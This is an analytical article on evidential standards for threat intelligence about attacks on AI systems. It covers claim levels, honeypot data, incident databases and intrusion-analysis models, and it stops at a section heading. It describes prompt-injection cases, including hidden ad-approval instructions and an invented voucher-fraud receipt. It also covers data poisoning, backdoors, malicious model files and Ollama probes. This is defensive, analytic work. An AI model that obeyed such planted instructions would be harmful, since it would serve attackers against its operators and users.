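# Evidential standards for threat intelligence about attacks on AI systems

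## What threat intelligence about attacks on AI systems has to establish

Threat intelligence is analysed information about who attacks computer systems, how they do it and with what effect. Analysts at security companies, government agencies and large technology firms produce it so that defenders can decide what to do. Most of it concerns networks and ordinary software, but some now concerns machine learning models and the data, tools and services around them. Readers of a threat intelligence report have to work out what its writers claim happened, and whether the evidence supports that claim or only a weaker one.

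A heading in a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, overstates the evidence. The team had been looking for web pages with hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. Under the heading "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", it describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Text in the page's code told any AI system that checks adverts to approve this one, and the team counted 24 attempts of this kind. But the team writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in real use. The body text is more accurate than the heading, describing an injection "designed to bypass" a review system.

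Unit 42 also graded attacks of this type as high in severity, on a scale from low to critical. The team explains that it graded by what the attacker wanted because defenders seldom see which injections succeed. That is reasonable, as long as readers don't take "high" as a measure of damage.

### How analysts produce it

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard definitions. Threat information is anything that might help an organisation protect itself or spot an attacker. It becomes threat intelligence once somebody has analysed, interpreted or enriched it enough to support a decision.

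Two kinds of threat information appear in almost every report. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that other defenders can search for in their own records, such as a server's address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). It suggests, but does not prove, that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have happened. The scam page's domain name was an indicator. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attacker's behaviour at three levels of detail. For the scam page, the tactic was to get a fraudulent advert past moderation, the technique was to plant instructions for a model in a web page, and the procedure was the particular wording and arrangement of the text on that page.

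Some conventional indicators carry over to AI systems easily. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) list hashes of malicious model files, which work exactly like hashes of any other malicious file. They also want indicators for things that older threat intelligence didn't have to cover, such as suspicious model weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), odd patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts. These are harder to match because a hash changes completely when one byte of the file changes, so they look to methods that score how similar two files are. The text of a prompt injection is even harder to match, since an attacker can reword it in seconds.

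Threat intelligence work starts with a question and proceeds through collection, analysis, publication and feedback. For example, an analyst might ask whether scammers try to fool AI ad checkers and whether they succeed. Collecting evidence for the first part means searching web pages, but the second part requires the records of a company that runs an ad checker. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to list their sources early and note the gaps, which would expose this problem before anyone started writing. Analysts then check that the information is correct and relevant, and connect it with other observations. Publication involves rules about who may see what. During feedback, recipients add context and corrections, and the publisher can withdraw an indicator that turns out to be wrong.

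### Attacks, misuse and accidents

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its surrounding system misbehave or leak information, or to copy or use either without permission. Misuse is the use of a working system to harm someone else. For example, a criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails is misusing the chatbot but not attacking it. An accident involves no adversary. If a chatbot invents a refund policy because it performs poorly, that is an accident, even if the error is expensive.

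*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sets a similar outer boundary by excluding failures that happen without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. The line between attack and misuse is harder to draw. Developers restrict their models to prevent harmful use, and people attack those restrictions, so the taxonomy has a category called "misuse violations". When a user tricks a model into dropping its restrictions and then has it write malicious software, the trick is an attack and what follows is misuse, and both may happen in a single conversation.

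One threat report may well cover attacks, misuse and accidents together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes the "dual nature" of the threat, draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, on Google's own model, Gemini, and on the group's own research. A team with sources like these can come across stolen accounts, harmful requests and plain malfunctions in the same week. The three can also occur in one chain of events. A thief might steal the key to a company's AI service (attack) and use it to write phishing emails (misuse), while the bill grows for a month because somebody set the spending alert wrongly (accident). Krawczyk and colleagues recommend the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, as one of the better sources for threat intelligence, but it also includes accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.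 An analyst studying attackers has to remove such cases first.

### The kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Readers of threat reports need to distinguish only six kinds of attack.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

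In data poisoning, the attacker places or changes training data, or documents that a model retrieves while answering, to alter the model's behaviour. One variety, the backdoor, leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or leave it in a web page, email or document that the model will read later.

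Extraction means questioning a model to get pieces of its training data, its hidden instructions, or enough information about its behaviour to build a copy. A distillation campaign collects a model's outputs on a large scale, without authorisation, to train another model on them.

Attackers use malicious model files to target people who download ready-made models. Many of these files use Pickle, a storage format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A year later, people were still finding files there that exploited the same weakness.

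The last kind is theft of access or infrastructure: keys, accounts, servers, or the software a model runs on. In late 2022, someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software, under the same name as a component of the machine learning framework PyTorch. Installers fetched this package instead of the real one, and it sent out usernames, network addresses and files from the victims' machines. NIST's taxonomy mostly leaves attacks on the hosting platform to older classifications. An analyst still needs to cover them, because Smith and Ingram judge that an attacker who already has a way into the surrounding system will often find such an attack more practical than a mathematically crafted input.

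### Five levels of claim

A writer can claim that one of these attacks is possible, that someone has demonstrated it, that a real adversary attempted it, that it succeeded, or that it caused harm. Each claim requires evidence that the previous one did not.

Ordinary software security offers a precedent in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which sets out the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's rules for adding a software flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not count, but an attempted attack does, even if the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract attackers). In a successful exploitation, the attacker goes on to take further unauthorised actions on the system. CISA uses "active exploitation" for both attempts and successes,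 so the term shows that someone tried to exploit a flaw but not that anyone succeeded. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a coarser scale for techniques against AI (feasible, demonstrated, realized), which a later section discusses.

CISA's test depends on whether malicious code ran. An attack on a chatbot may contain only sentences and no code, so the line between attempt and success has to depend on what the model and its tools did. In an invented example, a retailer's customer-service chatbot reads receipts that customers upload and can then use a tool to issue vouchers of up to £50. Someone thinks of hiding a line in a receipt that tells the model to issue the full £50 whatever the order was.

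An analyst can call this attack possible from the design of the retailer's chatbot alone, before anyone has tested or attacked it. The model reads text from strangers and has a tool that issues vouchers without an employee's approval. Published experiments on similar models would strengthen the argument.

For a demonstration, researchers have to run the attack as a test. For example, with the retailer's permission, a researcher uploads ten doctored receipts and gets three vouchers. The new evidence is the exact file, the date, the model version, the number of tries and successes, and the voucher tool's log. If the researcher used their own copy of the chatbot, readers also need to know what the copy lacked, because a fraud filter or a daily limit on vouchers might have stopped the attack. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from the academic literature often ignore operating conditions and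 may fail in practice.

It becomes an incident when the retailer finds a doctored receipt uploaded from an account that doesn't belong to a tester. To show an attempt, the retailer needs the file, the time, the account, and some reason to think the sender meant it to work, since a contractor running an unannounced test would leave the same file. CISA also asks for intent. On this scale, the scam page supports "attempted" because somebody put the instructions on a live page set up to take people's money.

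Suppose a file contains a hidden line telling a retailer's chatbot to issue a £50 voucher. To show that the attack succeeded, a report needs an entry in the voucher log that is tied to the conversation, was made after the model read the file, and is for an order that did not qualify. The chatbot's reply is not enough, because a language model can write "I have issued your voucher" without having used the tool. The order's eligibility matters because, if the retailer owed the customer £50 anyway, the hidden line may have changed nothing.

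Harm occurs when someone spends the voucher. The evidence for it is in the retailer's accounts, which show the redemption, the goods that left the warehouse and the money that was never recovered. If an employee had cancelled the voucher within the hour, the attack would still have succeeded, but the retailer would have lost almost nothing.

Investigators often find evidence of harm before they find evidence of an attack. An accountant who notices £20,000 too much in vouchers has good evidence of a loss but not of an attack, because a badly written discount rule would produce the same figure. A claim that an attack caused harm therefore has to include proof of the attack.

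Attribution, the judgement about who carried out an attack, is separate from the five levels. The retailer might know the name and address of the person behind a failed attempt but never learn who took the £20,000. The analysts' certainty is separate from both attribution and the levels. It involves likelihood and analytic confidence, which the section on stating uncertainty defines.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

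Someone who wants to check a claim about ordinary software can often repeat the attack on the same version and get the same result. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same receipt may produce a voucher on one try and a refusal on the next. If an attack works on one try in five and the tries are independent, there is about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that ten replays will all fail, so ten failures are weak evidence that the original report was wrong. An attack with a low success rate can still be a threat, because an attacker who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one voucher even if each try has only a one in a hundred chance of working.

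A second problem with replays is that the system may have changed since the incident. Companies replace models, rewrite the standing instructions that a chatbot receives and tighten their filters, often without telling anyone. Unless someone recorded the model version, instructions and settings at the time of the incident, a failed replay on the retailer's chatbot may mean only that the company has since fixed the fault.

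Those records of prompts, outputs, tool calls and log-ins make up the system's telemetry. A single company often holds the decisive part. Unit 42 could read every line of the scam page, but only the operator of an ad checker could have said whether its model processed the page and what result it returned. Johnson and colleagues describe why such companies share less than outsiders would like. Lawyers restrict what they may share, and logs can reveal to attackers what a defender can detect. Some companies will contribute only anonymously, so recipients may be unable to tell whether two matching accounts come from two independent sources or from one.

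Even complete records may not show whether an attack took place, because many attacks look like ordinary use. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with no inside knowledge uses the same interface as every customer. Someone copying a model by collecting its answers sends questions and receives replies, as a busy client does. Smith and Ingram add that attackers may aim to slow a system down or make it less accurate, and both problems also occur in neglected systems that no one has attacked.

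Harmless text can also look like an attack. Unit 42's lowest severity grade includes hidden instructions that are playful or protective, such as one that asks a visiting AI system for a flan recipe. When Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injected prompts, false alarms overwhelmed the early results. Many were prompts in research papers, teaching posts and security articles about prompt injection.

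## Collecting reports and reading the counts made from them

Where analysts look determines which attacks they find. Google's search of Common Crawl, for example, could find injected prompts on public web pages but not in private emails or in receipts that customers upload. The people who run a source may also benefit from reporting a high or low count. Readers therefore need to know what a total includes and who counted it.

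### Logs held by providers and victims

A company that offers a model to the public can see more of how people use it than anyone else can. Its logs contain every customer's prompts and the model's answers, along with account and payment details. An analyst at the company can notice that forty new accounts are asking variations of the same question, which no single customer could. Anthropic's figures on distillation campaigns, discussed in the section on attribution, depend on records like these.

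The provider can't report attackers it failed to notice, and it can't see much of what people do with its model's answers. It also has no records of how people use open models, which they run on their own machines. The provider decides what to publish, too. A report about attackers it caught makes the company look vigilant, and a report about rivals copying its model may help it get legal protection.

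An organisation that uses a model, like the retailer with the voucher chatbot, has the tool logs and accounts that show whether an attack worked. But it knows only about attacks on itself, and it may have deleted the prompts, since customers' conversations cost money to store and raise privacy problems. Victims often say little, because admitting to an attack can drive customers away. But a retailer that has lost £20,000 through its own badly written discount rule might prefer to blame a hacker.

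### Decoys

Researchers without access to anyone's logs can set up a decoy and record what strangers send it. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) did this in *OllamaDrama* for Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can list its models, send them prompts, or download and delete models on it.

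The team, at the Technical University of Denmark, ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. None used a language model. Each location had a simple decoy that gave fixed replies and a more elaborate one that tracked each visitor's session, answered basic sums and repeated words on request. The decoys also imitated the real software's delays, so a visitor who asked for a model that wasn't already loaded waited more than 50 seconds.

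The decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Grouped by purpose, they look like this:

| What the visitor wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software version or details of the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the prompts asked for simple arithmetic, such as 7 multiplied by 8. Elzer and colleagues think visitors were checking whether a working model was there, and perhaps which one. Only 19 prompts asked for something harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

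A small number of requests were much more aggressive. Roughly 100, or about one in 3,000 of the total, gave a file path or a web address as the model's name. Visitors who gave a file path were hoping to reach cloud passwords or private keys. Others sent scripts for mining cryptocurrency, and 27 requests tried to add a message to a model's instructions asking its users for a bitcoin "donation".

Even these don't all clearly count as attempted attacks. One visitor, on a Russian provider's network, tried several methods and gave its models names containing CVE numbers (public identifiers for software flaws), some of which don't exist. It also tried to create a model with an instruction to send user data to attacker.example.com, which a thief couldn't use to collect data because example.com is reserved for documentation. The visitor may well have been running an automated vulnerability scanner.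 Other requests used callback addresses from Interactsh, an open-source tool for security testing. Criminals also use such tools, so the requests alone don't establish intent.

The totals also depend heavily on a few visitors and on how the researchers built the decoys. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all requests in the study, while the typical address sent two or three. The simple decoys received 203,303 requests and the elaborate ones 87,584, although about the same number of addresses contacted each type. Elzer and colleagues attribute the difference to automated retries and repeated probing.

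The word used for the events being counted also matters. HIVE-AI, another decoy project, collected 16,682 requests at one site in 20 days, or 834 a day, and the Danish decoys averaged 866 a day each. The similar rates may be a coincidence, because the two projects imitated different services. Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI's total as "attack requests" and their own as "interactions", most of them probing. Calling their 290,887 interactions "attacks" would make the same data sound more frightening.

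Decoys like these attract people who scan the internet for open servers. Someone targeting a particular bank's chatbot has no reason to visit them, and a skilled attacker may recognise a decoy and leave. These decoys have no model or real files behind them, so they can't show that an attack would have succeeded. Researchers who have spent months on a decoy would also rather report attacks than report that they found none. Elzer and colleagues have published their code and a pseudonymised version of their data, so others can repeat the count.

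### Scans of servers and model repositories

Internet scans produce some of the largest numbers in the field. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and 152,137 in a study by Xu and colleagues. The larger figure is a running total over 362 days. It still includes servers that were shut down in the first month, and it may count a server twice if its address changes.

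A count of exposed systems measures what attackers could reach, not how often they attack. An article by Trend Micro, a company that sells security products, blurs this distinction. It reports finding 1,453 AI models with exploitable weaknesses in exposed registries, which are online stores of packaged software, and says that attackers are "increasingly targeting" the infrastructure that supports AI. That may be true, but the count doesn't show whether attacks have increased.

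People who scan model repositories at least find files that somebody made and uploaded, but they can still overcount. Krawczyk and colleagues list four malicious files that the security company ReversingLabs identified on Hugging Face, which are two models, each stored in two formats. They also report that another security company, NSFOCUS, investigated nine malicious models from a single Hugging Face user, which could be counted as nine attacks or as one attacker.

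The files in that case may not have come from an attacker. Two of the four internet addresses that NSFOCUS examined belong to research networks, in Sri Lanka and South Korea. A criminal could have been using a hijacked university computer, but a researcher testing Hugging Face's defences would leave similar traces. A scan of the repository can't show which it was, or whether anyone loaded the files. The companies that publish these findings often sell the scanners, so they gain from a high count.

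### MITRE ATLAS and its case studies

*ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of how adversaries attack AI systems, run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The July 2026 release lists techniques under 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration (getting stolen material out). Case studies show how people combined the techniques. MITRE bases the catalogue on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams (people who attack a system to test it) and academic research about what is possible.

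Each technique has one of three maturity labels. "Feasible" means research has shown that the technique works, "demonstrated" means a red team has used it on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real adversary has used it in an attack. The "realized" label doesn't indicate whether the adversary succeeded or did any harm.

The labels roughly indicate what evidence MITRE has collected, but they are a poor guide to how common or dangerous a technique is. Reading technical blogs to learn how a company uses AI is labeled only "feasible", presumably because nobody has documented a case, although attackers surely do it. Downloading public AI models and data is labeled "realized", but people do that every day for ordinary reasons.

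The case studies have a different label, either "incident" for an attack by a real adversary or "exercise" for a test or demonstration by researchers. Anyone using the case studies to count real attacks on AI systems has to exclude the exercises. They also have to exclude cases of misuse, because ATLAS covers attacks carried out with AI as well as attacks on it.

Outsiders, including companies with a commercial interest, can submit case studies to ATLAS. Trend Micro submitted what it calls "our latest discovery", which became case AML.CS0028. The company describes the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against a model in the cloud. That phrase could mean that criminals poisoned a customer's model, or that Trend Micro's researchers found a real weakness and showed how to use it. Readers should check how ATLAS labels the case before they repeat the company's description.

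In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined how many "real-world" cases were in fact real-world attacks. To qualify, an attack had to happen outside academia, against an unwilling organisation, and with intent to harm. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added some well-known papers. After they excluded cases with no independent account and cases in which people did everything by hand, eight remained.

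Six of the eight were laboratory work, tests without malice, or flaws that outsiders found and reported to the company. One of these was a way to get malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that it treated as harmless. In the clearest real attack, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a government facial recognition system and issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. In the remaining case, Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied.

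The eight are not a random sample, so two out of eight is not an estimate for ATLAS as a whole. The rule against attacks by hand is also questionable. It excluded the 2016 case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages, and today it would exclude a scammer who typed a prompt injection. But the exercise shows how much a list can shrink when someone checks which entries count as "real".

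Researchers' demonstrations are still valuable because they describe exactly what works under stated conditions, but those conditions are often narrow. Raff and colleagues discuss an attack on a voice-recognition system that seems to need a room of known size and a fixed distance between speaker and microphone. Another team copied a commercial translation model, but only for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues calculate that copying the whole service would mean repeating the work more than 5,000 times, so an attacker might as well build a translator instead. Researchers also have an incentive to report success, since a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one.

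### The AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. It records potential harms as "issues". The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses that contributors have found in models and systems. If someone stole £50 through the retailer's chatbot, the theft would belong in the Incident Database, while the flaw in the chatbot could go into AVID even before anyone had exploited it.

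Neither database requires an entry to involve an attacker. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, people who enter incidents can record what an attacker intended, but the field is optional and most reports contain only basic details such as a title, a date and the parties involved. That makes it hard to separate attacks from accidents automatically. AVID covers bias and poor performance as well as security. One entry describes a model that judged the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" differently depending on the country that followed. The entry's number begins with 2025, but someone pointed out the problem on Twitter in March 2022, so a chart of entries by the year in their numbers wouldn't show when the problems arose.

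The databases also differ greatly in size. In March 2026 the Incident Database had 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, and a journalist could cite either number. AVID listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, with no vulnerabilities after 2023. That gap reflects how much time its contributors had and isn't evidence that AI systems became safer in 2024. The organisations behind both databases want people to take AI failures seriously, so they have little reason to reject doubtful cases.

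### Surveys and an old forecast

Another way to find out about attacks is to ask the people who run machine learning systems. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations and found that 25 didn't know how to secure their machine learning systems. As Raff and colleagues note, only six were ready to assign staff to making models more resistant to attack. These answers are about readiness, so we can't use them to count how many of the 28 had been attacked. Organisations that don't know how to protect a model may also not know how to recognise an attack on one.

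Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners, asking about attacks as well as attitudes. This makes their survey a better basis for an estimate, but the sample is still small. If, for example, seven of 139 people reported an attack (5%), the true share could plausibly be anything from 2.5% to 10%, even if the sample were perfectly random. Samples like this are rarely random, because people who have had trouble with attacks or sell protection against them are more likely to answer. The survey is also too old to be much use for estimating attacks on chatbots that can use tools, such as the retailer's.

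In 2020, people in the field were quoting a prediction by Gartner, a market research company, that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. That would have been an unremarkable share of attacks on AI systems, but as a share of all cyberattacks it would have meant an enormous number of incidents.

Later counts don't support the forecast. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that found 11,497 cybersecurity incidents worldwide between October 2023 and March 2025. Thirty per cent of those would be about 3,450 attacks on AI in 18 months. Researchers who searched ATLAS and the AI Incident Database in 2025, in a study described below, found 38 threats. Public databases miss many cases, but they would have to miss about 99% of them for the two figures to agree.

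The figure of 11,497 is also unreliable. The study reports incidents in "257 countries", which is more than exist. An earlier dataset by the same lead researcher has 77,623 attack records over 14 months, nearly nine times as many per month, and it includes things like spam. Researchers can't calculate the share of cyberattacks aimed at AI until they decide what counts as a cyberattack.

### Counts built from other counts

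Many published totals combine existing lists, and the differences between the lists tend to get lost. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) analyses 93 threats to machine learning, of which 26 come from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic literature. Almost 60% of the threats are therefore ones that researchers wrote about. The abstract describes the 26 from ATLAS as "real-world incidents", although ATLAS also contains exercises.

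Foundjem and colleagues report that convolutional neural networks, a design used mostly for images, are among the most targeted models. These networks would probably rank near the top of any list drawn mainly from papers, whatever criminals were doing, because academics have used them to test attacks for years. Foundjem and colleagues' examples also include GPT-2, a language model with a different design.

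Krawczyk and colleagues repeat the same finding from an earlier study by Tidjon and Khomh, which they say covers 89 "real-world" attack scenarios. Tidjon and Khomh also worked on the 2025 study, and both studies used ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The two studies probably share many cases, though a reader could mistake them for the work of separate teams that reached the same conclusion from 182 different cases.

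The largest count in this group, 500 adversarial attacks, needs the most caution. Krawczyk and colleagues write that it comes from an analysis of the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", and that 53.6% of the attacks targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. They cite *Adversarial Threats to AI-Driven Systems* (2025), which Olutimehin and colleagues posted on SSRN, a site where researchers share papers, often before peer review. Krawczyk and colleagues do not explain who compiled the dataset or what counted as an attack.

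The total of exactly 500 is another reason for doubt, because it looks more like a sample or an artificial dataset than a count of everything that happened. The percentages work out to whole numbers (268, 176 and 56), so they may still describe a real table with 500 rows. But 500 is far too large for ATLAS's case studies. Trend Micro's case was number 28, and Foundjem and colleagues got only 26 threats from ATLAS. Anyone using the dataset as evidence of how often attackers target AI should first find out where its entries came from.

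### When an absence of reports is evidence

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a lack of reports that attacks don't happen. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attack is to be reported. Suppose there have been ten attacks, each with a 50% chance of being noticed and reported. The chance of no reports is then about 0.1% (0.5^10), so a lack of reports would be strong evidence against ten attacks. If each attack has only a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports is about 90% (0.99^10), and a lack of reports is very weak evidence.

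The Danish decoys provide an example of each. Ollama has a command for copying a model, and the decoys would have recorded any attempt to use it. Nobody tried in 84 days, which is good evidence that the people scanning for open Ollama servers weren't interested in copying models on them. Elzer and colleagues also recorded no lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to others nearby. But the decoys gave visitors nowhere to go, and Elzer and colleagues acknowledge that their design didn't cover lateral movement, so this second zero isn't evidence about attackers.

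Data poisoning is a harder case. Raff and colleagues looked for real poisoning by attackers with little or no inside knowledge and found none. They suspect that such attacks are too difficult, which is plausible, but the victims of a good backdoor might never find out. Their selection rule also contributed to the result. They describe Tay as a chatbot that Twitter users poisoned. Those users had no inside knowledge, but the final list excludes Tay because they did it by hand.

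A company can better estimate how common attacks are on its own system by checking a random sample of inputs, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If experts examine 300 random inputs and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of all inputs. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of inputs checked. This assumes that the experts would recognise an attack. If they would miss half of all attacks, the limit doubles to about 2%. The section on weighing an attack against other explanations describes how researchers examined a phishing detector's inputs.

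### What a bad estimate costs

The base rate of attacks is the share of all inputs that are attacks. Companies need it to decide whether to use a robust model, one trained to resist adversarial examples, because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a company can reasonably give up in exchange for robustness.

Call the normal model's accuracy A, the share of inputs that are attacks p, and the accuracy lost by making the model robust z. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model. It therefore gets all the attacks wrong, plus its usual share of everything else:

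(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + Ap

The robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. If all errors are equally bad and training costs nothing, the two models are equally good when z = A × p. If the other model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, this happens when z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%.

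Suppose a company believes the 1% figure and buys a robust model, which lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. The table shows the results over a million inputs if the true share of attacks is different.

| True share of attacks | Largest loss worth accepting | Errors, normal model | Errors, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 50,950 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 59,500 | 59,000 |
| 5% | 4.75 points | 97,500 | 59,000 |

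If the company's estimate was right, it has avoided 500 errors, which is hardly worth the effort. If the true share is 0.1%, it has added 8,050 errors. A company that assumed 0.1% and kept its normal model would have made a worse mistake if the true share was 5%, because it could have avoided 38,500 errors.

The assumptions matter as much as the base rate. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that success rate, the acceptable loss when 1% of cases are attacks falls from 0.95 to about 0.31 points. But a successful fraud may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs ten times as much, the same equation with the original success rate allows a loss of about 8.7 points. Training a robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

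Raff and colleagues advise most companies against using robust models. They rate how often different attacks occur as "low", "medium" or close to zero, and say these ratings come partly from judgement. The public counts can't replace the ratings, because decoys have no ordinary customers and incident databases don't record how many inputs caused no trouble. Neither source gives the share of a real service's inputs that are attacks, so a company has to measure its own traffic. If its experts check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, it can put the share below about 0.1%. If its current model is 95% accurate and all errors are equally harmful, it shouldn't give up more than about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model.

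## Describing an incident with models borrowed from intrusion analysis

Analysts have to describe an incident so that others can compare it with their own cases. Most borrow their terms from investigations of break-ins to ordinary computer networks. These terms work well when an attack on an AI system resembles such a break-in, but some of them change meaning when applied to a chatbot.

### The kill chain

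Around 2011, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, analysts at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, published the intrusion kill chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. It divides a break-in into seven stages. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), packs malicious software into something that looks harmless, such as a PDF (weaponization), and sends it (delivery). The software starts running, usually through a flaw in another program (exploitation), and installs a back door (installation). The back door contacts a server from which the intruder can send orders (command and control). The intruder must complete these six stages before doing what they came for, such as copying files (actions on objectives).

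An intruder has to get through every stage, so defenders can stop the attack at any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues give an example from March 2009. On 3 March, someone posing as an employee of an aerospace institute sent five people a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. The next day the same sender tried again with a document about a missile defence conference. The third email, on 23 March, had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft didn't know about. Lockheed Martin still caught it, because the intruder had reused the back door from the first two emails and an internet address from the second.

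Hutchins and colleagues put "N/A" for the "actions on objectives" phase in their table of the three attempts because the intruder never reached it. They could have guessed from the subjects of the first two emails that the intruder wanted weapons research, but they didn't include a guess in the table.

These models let analysts reason backwards. If a team finds a back door contacting its server, it can infer that the earlier stages succeeded, even if nobody has found the email that started the attack. This is sound for an ordinary break-in, because a back door can't run on a machine it never reached. The team still has to look for the email, since it can't block the next one without knowing how the first got in.

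### The Diamond Model

The kill chain puts events in order, but an analyst also needs a way to describe each event. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a report for the US Department of Defense, describes every event by four main features. An adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as a server or an email account) against a victim. The four features form the corners of a diamond, and analysts can follow the lines between them. For example, an analyst who knows the address of an attacker's server can look for other victims whose machines have contacted it.

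In the invented case of the retailer's voucher chatbot, the capability is the line hidden in the receipt, the infrastructure is the account and internet connection the sender used, and the victim is the retailer. The adversary is unknown and left blank. Caltagirone and colleagues expect this for most events, at least when a team first discovers them, and they treat any blank as a gap to investigate.

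They write an event formally as a list of pairs:

E = ⟨⟨Adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨Capability, c₂⟩, ⟨Infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨Victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

Each c is the analyst's confidence in that one feature. The dots stand for further features, including the time, the stage of the attack, the resources the attacker needed and the result, which can be recorded as success, failure or unknown. The retailer's analyst can therefore be almost certain of what the receipt contained and still record the result as unknown. A single confidence value for the whole incident would hide that difference.

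Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish the people and organisations an attacker targets from the assets the attacker uses to reach them. An asset can be the victim in one event and part of the attacker's infrastructure in the next. This helps describe incidents involving AI systems with tools. If someone hijacks an email assistant and makes it send malicious messages to a colleague, the assistant is the victim in the first event and infrastructure in the second.

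### Ranking indicators by what they cost the attacker

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a long report on a Chinese hacking group, with appendices full of indicators. Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, complained that defenders were discussing the list of domain names and neglecting the information about more than 40 of the group's tools. He ranked indicators by how much trouble attackers face once defenders can block them.

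File hashes are at the bottom of the ranking, because any change to a file gives it a new one. Internet addresses are almost as easy to replace. A new domain name takes slightly more effort, since someone has to register it and may have to wait a day or two before it works everywhere. Traces that an attacker's software leaves on a network or machine, such as a misspelt program name in its web requests, are next, because the attacker has to find and fix them. The tools themselves are above those traces. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top, because an attacker who can no longer use them has to learn a new way of working. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for writing better detection rules, which a research centre at MITRE based on this ranking.

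The pyramid ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, which readers can easily mistake for a ranking of evidence. Bianco calls hashes the most accurate kind of indicator, since two different files almost never have the same one. A matching hash is excellent evidence that a particular file is on a machine, even though the attacker could easily have changed it. A matching technique, such as sending malicious PDFs, is much weaker evidence that two attacks are connected, because thousands of unrelated criminals use it.

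The exact wording of a prompt injection belongs at the bottom of the pyramid, and the method, such as writing instructions in the same colour as the page, belongs near the top. But changing methods may be easier for these attackers than it was for the hackers Mandiant tracked, because people publish new ways to trick language models all the time and an attacker can try one in an afternoon.

### ATLAS and the kill chain for prompts

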